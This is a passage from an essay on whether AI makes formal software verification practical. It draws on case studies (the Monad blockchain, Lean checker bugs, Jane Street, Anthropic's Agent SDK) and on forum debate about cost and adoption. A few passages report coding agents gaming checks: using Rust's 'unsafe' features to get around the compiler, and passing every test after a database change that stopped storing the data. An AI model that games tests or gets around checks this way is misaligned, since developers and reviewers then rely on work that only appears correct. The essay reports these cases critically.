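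In a post about the test, the computer scientist John Regehr (regehr, 2026) recalled fuzzing CompCert, a verified C compiler, some 15 years earlier. That project found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but found some in its unverified front end. Both cases support QuadrupleA's point about a program's surroundings, and both also show that the proofs held for the code they covered.

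The Monad blockchain is a better test of existing industrial code, because its developer, Category Labs, wants to verify the C++ that the network runs. The company began in early 2025 with the parts it considered riskiest. Monad settles the order of transactions before executing them, so the software that accepts a transaction uses account balances from three blocks earlier, and the owner may have spent the money since then. Monad therefore reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. Category Labs proved in Rocq that the fee for every accepted transaction can be paid, because the chain would halt if one could not.

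The team found an error in the design while trying to prove it correct, before anyone had written the code. The original design checked only the sender's balance, although a transaction from Bob can sometimes spend Alice's money. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category Labs guesses that agents would now do over 95% of it and cut the time to less than a week.

That proof covered a model of the design, and the C++ version still had a bug, which crashed one computer on the test network. Another feature had just changed what reading an account balance meant, and the new code did not account for the change. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed the bug when it reviewed the code, but found it when given a formal specification and asked for a counterexample.

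This case also bears on a disagreement about whether verified parts make a verified whole. De Moura had argued that they do, if each part is proved against a shared specification. A commenter on the programmers' site Lobsters called this a mistake, in regulator's thread *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* In Monad, two features clashed because one relied on an assumption that its programmers had not made explicit. A proof of the combined code would have exposed the clash, as the company itself says. So de Moura's argument holds when the shared specification includes everything the parts rely on, which is hard to achieve when several teams are changing the software at once.

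The company has since proved that the C++ function matches the model. It translates C++ into Rocq with a framework called BRiCk, which does much of the routine reasoning, while language models often supply the harder steps. In another part of the client, this method exposed code that read one array through a pointer into the array next to it. The C++ standard does not allow this, even though the arrays are adjacent in memory, so a compiler may produce wrong results. Claude had also missed that bug, even with a hint about what kind to look for.

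Such tools are still unusual. When a Tweag engineer tried writing a small logic solver with a language model in September, the engineer kept both the program and its proofs in Rocq because there seemed to be no mature system for writing them in separate languages (Tweag, 2026). However, BlueRock (2026) lists a hypervisor, device drivers and Monad as production code it has used its C++ proof tools on.

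Much of Monad remains unproved. Category Labs verified its parallel execution only for an older, simplified version of the code, and has not verified the Rust program that accepts transactions. The fee proof assumes seven properties of the software that executes transactions. Category Labs plans to verify the database and the smart contract compiler but has not yet done so. For the staking code, it instead ran random tests against a model, then planted bugs to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests missed one bug because they never created enough validators, the participants who run the network, to reach it.

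The agents also need supervision. They often spend days on a proof, and sometimes the statement they are trying to prove is false. When asked directly for a counterexample, they tend to find one at once, so the company's simple remedy is to ask for counterexamples first and attempt a proof only if none turns up. In evakhoury's thread, skissane had worried that an agent might get stuck and leave a human expert to sort things out, and GTP added that the expert would then face unfamiliar code.

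Its account is a company's description of its own work, with small trials and an invitation to apply for jobs. But it describes failures in detail, and the company now plans to verify the whole execution client, which it did not consider realistic in 2025. Given this account and the security proofs that Smith reported for 123 open-source libraries, the flat claim that AI cannot prove real software correct is untenable. AI can prove selected parts and properties correct, with people choosing what to prove. Nobody has yet shown that it can verify a large application together with everything the application depends on.

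### How far to trust the checker

Kleppmann trusted the checker partly because he considered it verified, but that overstates the case for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) proves only parts of a Lean checker correct, and the work uncovered one bug.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its checker, and a second, independent checker accepted it because of a different bug. In the account skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean team says it released a fix one hour after receiving the report. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, expresses no pleasure at Lean's trouble and notes that Isabelle has had such bugs too. More bugs followed in Lean, including one that let it accept a very short false proof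 of Fermat's theorem until a later fix. The title of the Trail of Bits post refers to that proof.

AI makes these bugs more important, because an agent that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find one by accident. AI also helps to remove them, and Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering another. The practical defence is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since a false proof will then pass only if every checker has a flaw that lets it through. The Collatz episode shows that a false proof can pass this test, but that is much harder than getting a bug past a human reviewer.

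## The objection that companies have little reason to adopt verification

Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs cheaper than the bugs they prevent. Several commenters in evakhoury's thread argued that bugs were never very expensive or that AI would make them cheap too. Others doubted that companies would adopt verification even if it saved them money.

### Bugs a company can live with

socketcluster pointed out that big technology companies run important software for millions of simultaneous users, and that this software has bugs. If they can tolerate bugs, so can most others. rodphil, who was building systems out of very small services that Claude Code could run and try out immediately, took the argument further. Companies pay for verification and thorough tests because fixing problems in production costs more. rodphil suspected that AI would make those fixes so cheap that much of the earlier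 effort would stop paying.

jcranmer replied that bugs have a cost even when fixes are cheap, and asked whether rodphil would want a payroll program developed this way, where the bug might be "oops, you didn't get paid."

The two were talking about different costs. If n bugs reach users, and each does harm h and costs r to repair, the total cost is B = n(h + r). AI may push r towards zero, but h remains. The table uses invented figures for two programs, each with 20 bugs a year.

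| Program | Harm per bug | Yearly cost if a repair costs $2,000 | Yearly cost if a repair costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dashboard | $500 | $50,000 | $12,000 |
| Payroll | $50,000 | $1,040,000 | $1,002,000 |

Cheap repairs cut the cost of the dashboard's bugs by three quarters but the cost of payroll bugs by only 4%. Quick repairs can also limit harm that builds up over time, though they don't recover stolen money.

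Kleppmann noted that users bear much of the harm from bugs. A company that pays only for repairs therefore has the incentives rodphil describes, even if its customers would be better off with a proof.

For some software, both h and r are high. DennisP gave the example of smart contracts, programs that control money on a blockchain. Attackers can read the code, a mistake can let them steal large sums, and nobody can change the program once it is running. Developers of smart contracts already spend heavily on human auditors, so they can afford verification.

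AI may also be raising h. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Anthropic sells such AI, but the point weakens socketcluster's inference, because companies learned to live with bugs when exploiting them required scarce skills.

### The last one per cent

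Hillel Wayne argued in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, an essay that predates this debate, that software that is 90, 95 or 99% correct is far cheaper than software that is 100% correct. Wayne's example of fast progress was Microsoft's IronFleet project, which produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years. Wayne calculates this as four lines a day, including weekends and holidays, which is about six per working day. Cleanroom, a method based on careful documentation and very thorough code review, can get below one bug per thousand lines without proofs, and teams that use it deliver at least as fast as others.

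This is a better argument than socketcluster's, because it compares proofs with the next best method. If tests and types already prevent 95% of the losses from bugs, a proof can save only the remaining 5%, plus whatever code review it replaces.

Wayne also distinguished two obstacles. Code is technically hard to verify. Designs are much easier to verify, for instance with TLA+, but programmers don't see the point. They distrust anything that is not code or tied to it, and neglect designs as they neglect documentation. AI directly addresses the technical difficulty but does little to change programmers' attitudes. Wayne thought those attitudes could change, since automated testing and code review had gone from niche to normal in twenty years, though contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees, had stayed niche.

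alexgotoi was more pessimistic about organisations. Many cannot keep their tests passing, so alexgotoi did not expect them to agree on a precise specification and let it block a release. Joker_vD predicted that once proofs became too hard to keep up to date, people would drop them and go on maintaining their integration tests.

Kleppmann also expected culture to become the limiting factor, but he meant that people would have to realise that verification had become practical. The managers alexgotoi describes could know this and still release the software on Friday without verifying it. A customer, insurer or regulator who demanded proofs might change their decision.

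Research on adoption has found more mundane obstacles. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026), an experience report, cites surveys in which experts named untrained engineers, a steep learning curve, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, and a poor fit with industrial design processes. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on interviews with 30 practitioners, also lists the work of maintaining proofs and too little control over automation. AI can ease the learning curve and help maintain proofs, but more automation could make the lack of control worse.

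### Checks that engineers barely notice

Some commenters expected verification to spread in a less visible form. alexgotoi thought it would catch on at the "boring edges" if it looked like another automatic pre-release check, because half the organisation would dismiss anything called "verification" as a research project. pedrozieg imagined a button for proving one property of one module, with the proof engine hidden. the_duke preferred stricter programming languages, and had found that language models produced correct code more often in Rust than in Python or JavaScript because Rust's compiler rejects more mistakes, which the model then fixes.

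Developer Markus Eisele's *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (November 2026) describes a small version of this. Eisele added TLA+ and Lean checks alongside ordinary Java tests so that an inventory rule would stay in force after the coding agent's prompt was gone. The lighter methods differ in how they handle a rule such as "stock never becomes negative".

| Method | How it treats the rule | Does it prove the rule for the program? |
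|---|---|---|
| Property-based test | Tries thousands of generated orders | No |
| Contract checked while the program runs | Stops an order that would break the rule | No |
| Model checking | Searches the states of a simplified inventory | Only for the model |
| Refinement type (a type with a condition attached) | Rejects code that might store a negative number | Yes |
| Proof of a single property | Shows that every operation keeps stock at zero or above | Yes |

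Simon Willison, writing as simonw, said that coding agents become useful when they can check their own work. The simplest check is to run the code and see what happens. A test suite shows which cases fail, and linters and fuzzers find further problems. Willison placed formal verification on the same scale as these checks. A failed test gives the agent one bad input, while a failed proof points to a condition that the agent has not established for all inputs.

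pron answered that a way to check solutions does not make a hard problem easy, and that on some tasks no amount of testing may get an agent to succeed. Agents can also dodge strict checks. formerly_proven had seen them use Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off some of the compiler's protection, when the proper solution was difficult. And tests provide feedback too. momojo cited simonw's use of an agent and an exhaustive test suite to translate a Python library into JavaScript, and expected testing frameworks to benefit more than TLA+.

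Widespread use of pedrozieg's button would fulfil Kleppmann's prediction, even if most engineers never saw a proof. It would still fall short of his more ambitious picture, in which people stop looking at generated code. Ordinary type systems should not count. gizmo686 observed that they are a limited form of formal verification and already mainstream, so if they counted, the prediction was true before Kleppmann made it. More tests and linters should not count either, since they do not prove that a property holds for all inputs.

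### Jane Street changes its mind

The trading firm Jane Street made the clearest reversal of any company. On 7 June 2026, Yaron Minsky wrote in *Formal Methods and the Future of Programming* that he had told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in formal methods, but had stopped saying so.

Jane Street had relied heavily on types but, apart from special cases such as hardware, had considered proofs too expensive even for its most critical software. Minsky did not think this old position had been wrong. Like Kleppmann, he used seL4 as an example of the expense.

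Coding agents changed his view of both costs and benefits. They let more people use verification tools, although they cannot construct every difficult proof by themselves. Programmers often know why a system works but not how to express the reason in a form a proof assistant accepts, and an agent can help with that.

The first benefit is less work for reviewers. Jane Street finds that agents write useful code, but it is often too complicated, has odd bugs and ignores rules the rest of the codebase follows, so people spend a lot of time checking it. The second is feedback for models, both during training and while they write code. Minsky values tests, but they cover only some of a program's possible states. A type system can exclude a whole class of errors, such as data races, in which parts of a program access the same data at once without proper coordination. He concedes that programmers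 can get around the types, but a company can track and ban the ways of doing so.

The firm is now hiring a formal methods team in London and New York. It hopes to make these methods as widely useful as its type system. It may put specifications into the types, restrict how programs share and change data to make proofs easier, or build proof techniques into the language.

Minsky said Jane Street was well placed to do this because it controls its programming language, OxCaml, and can change it to suit proofs, and because its programmers want such features. They complain when promised additions to the type system arrive late. Language designers usually struggle to get anyone to use their ideas for real work, so willing programmers may be the rarer advantage. Having them also means that Jane Street has largely solved the cultural problem that worried alexgotoi, so it is a poor guide to what other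 companies will do.

The post does not mention Kleppmann, though a commenter called awinter-py linked to his essay in the discussion. Jane Street does not share Kleppmann's hope of ignoring the code. Antithesis' *Now more than ever* summarises a talk at that year's Bug Bash conference in which Minsky said that code review remained crucial and that AI should increase people's understanding.

### Objections to Jane Street's plan

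Much of the discussion in eatonphil's Hacker News thread, *Formal methods and the future of programming*, was about whether the plan would work outside Jane Street. spenrose guessed that much of Jane Street's code implements well-defined algorithms, unlike user interfaces or exploratory work. petra replied that nobody can define the ideal Google results page, but that probably over 90% of the code behind it has a clear job. jdw64, who described moving from market to market looking for ways to make money, called such methods a luxury and preferred to take risks and fix things quickly. ngruhn answered that AI had made the cautious approach much cheaper.

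pron objected to the price. If AI cut the cost of verifying a program from $1 billion to $100 million, verification would still not be mainstream, and the people guiding the AI would still have to be experts. That is a fair warning about whole applications. For a single property the starting point can be far lower: Category Labs' proof about transaction fees took four person-weeks by hand.

Veserv claimed that complete specifications of programs longer than about 1,000 lines are usually several times longer than the code, and harder to understand. According to rzmmm, the specification of the seL4 kernel has 4,900 lines, a little over half as many as the kernel. This shows that a specification can be shorter than the code, although one carefully designed kernel does not refute a claim about what is usual.

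eddiepete wondered why a model that writes sloppy code would write better verification code. jsenn replied, as Kleppmann had, that the checker catches bad proofs, which leaves the worry about specifications. cadamsdotcom saw no need for proofs at all, having had great success with tests written before the code. Such tests can even check efficiency, for instance that a request makes 3 database queries and not 103.

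### More computing power also improves testing

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* goes further than Minsky. It argues that AI has made proofs abundant, and that the remaining problem is connecting them. Researchers have defined the C language in dozens of incompatible ways, so a proof from one framework rarely helps in another. Galois wants shared definitions of every major language, compilers that come with proofs of correctness, and common foundations for verification tools.

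Galois sells verification work, so its title should not carry much weight. It also concedes that verified systems are "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated". It argues that the world needs verification but does not explain why a particular company would pay for it.

Cheaper computing also helps testing, which competes with verification. A company can run more tests without hiring anyone who understands proofs. This works well for common bugs but poorly for very rare ones. Suppose a program fails on a single value of a 64-bit input. At a billion tests a second, trying every value would take about 585 years, and with ten times the computing power it would still take about 58. Modern fuzzers do better than this by steering towards code they have not yet reached, but they can't guarantee that they will find the bug.

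For many companies, a bug that only a rare input value triggers hardly matters, because no customer will ever enter that value. An attacker, however, can read the code and work out which value to send. More computing power therefore strengthens the case for testing ordinary software, while proofs are more useful for software that attackers target.

Verification can also make software faster. UltraSane reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had doubled the speed of code that authorises requests, because verification let engineers optimise it more aggressively. Ben Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, made a similar argument about agents. He had written about one that passed every test after making a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. An agent that must preserve a proved property can try bold changes without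 that risk. Kleppmann did not include this benefit in his cost comparison, though it may appeal to managers more than the absence of bugs.

### Adoption by late 2026

Surveys show a growing need to check AI-generated code in some way. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 72% of those who had tried AI coding tools used them every day. *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) reported that respondents estimated 42% of the code they committed was AI-generated or AI-assisted. Sonar's *Developer Survey report* found that fewer than half always verified AI code before committing it. In November, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) described another study that found verification lagging behind. "Verification" in such surveys can mean reading the code or running tests,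 so they measure the gap that proofs might fill, not the use of proofs.

Research specifically about formal methods is less encouraging. Chiari (2025) described their industrial use as siloed, with few success stories, some of them anecdotal. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, still found significant barriers to adoption, including the expertise needed to build an accurate model.

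Companies in the field report more interest in verification. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) says formal methods are being used more often in audits as AI gets better at them, though the company sells audits. The US government is funding related work through TRACTOR, a defence research programme for translating C into Rust. Galois cites the programme as evidence that AI can translate software on a large scale, and wants the next step to be translations with proofs.

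A case at Anthropic shows what companies may want from the tools. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcomed the result but noted that it did not show that the code was correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, yet their observation supports the middle position that a formal model can be worth building because it finds bugs and guides tests before anyone completes a proof.

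The examples differ in how far they have got.

| Organisation | What it has done | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Started hiring a team | Plan |
| Anthropic, Agent SDK | Used formal models to find bugs | Bug fixes, without a proof of the whole |
| Anthropic and Theorem | Proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries | Research result about existing code |
| Category Labs | Proved that C++ code for Monad's fee check matches its model | Proof about a blockchain's production code |
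| AWS, as UltraSane reported | Verified and sped up authorisation code | Verified code in use |

The verification of the 123 libraries is the largest of these results, and the proofs cover the libraries' compiled code. But Anthropic and Theorem chose to verify them, so the result is better evidence of what AI can do than of what the libraries' own developers are willing to pay for. AWS and Category Labs had commercial reasons to verify their own code, and both run systems in which an error could be very costly.
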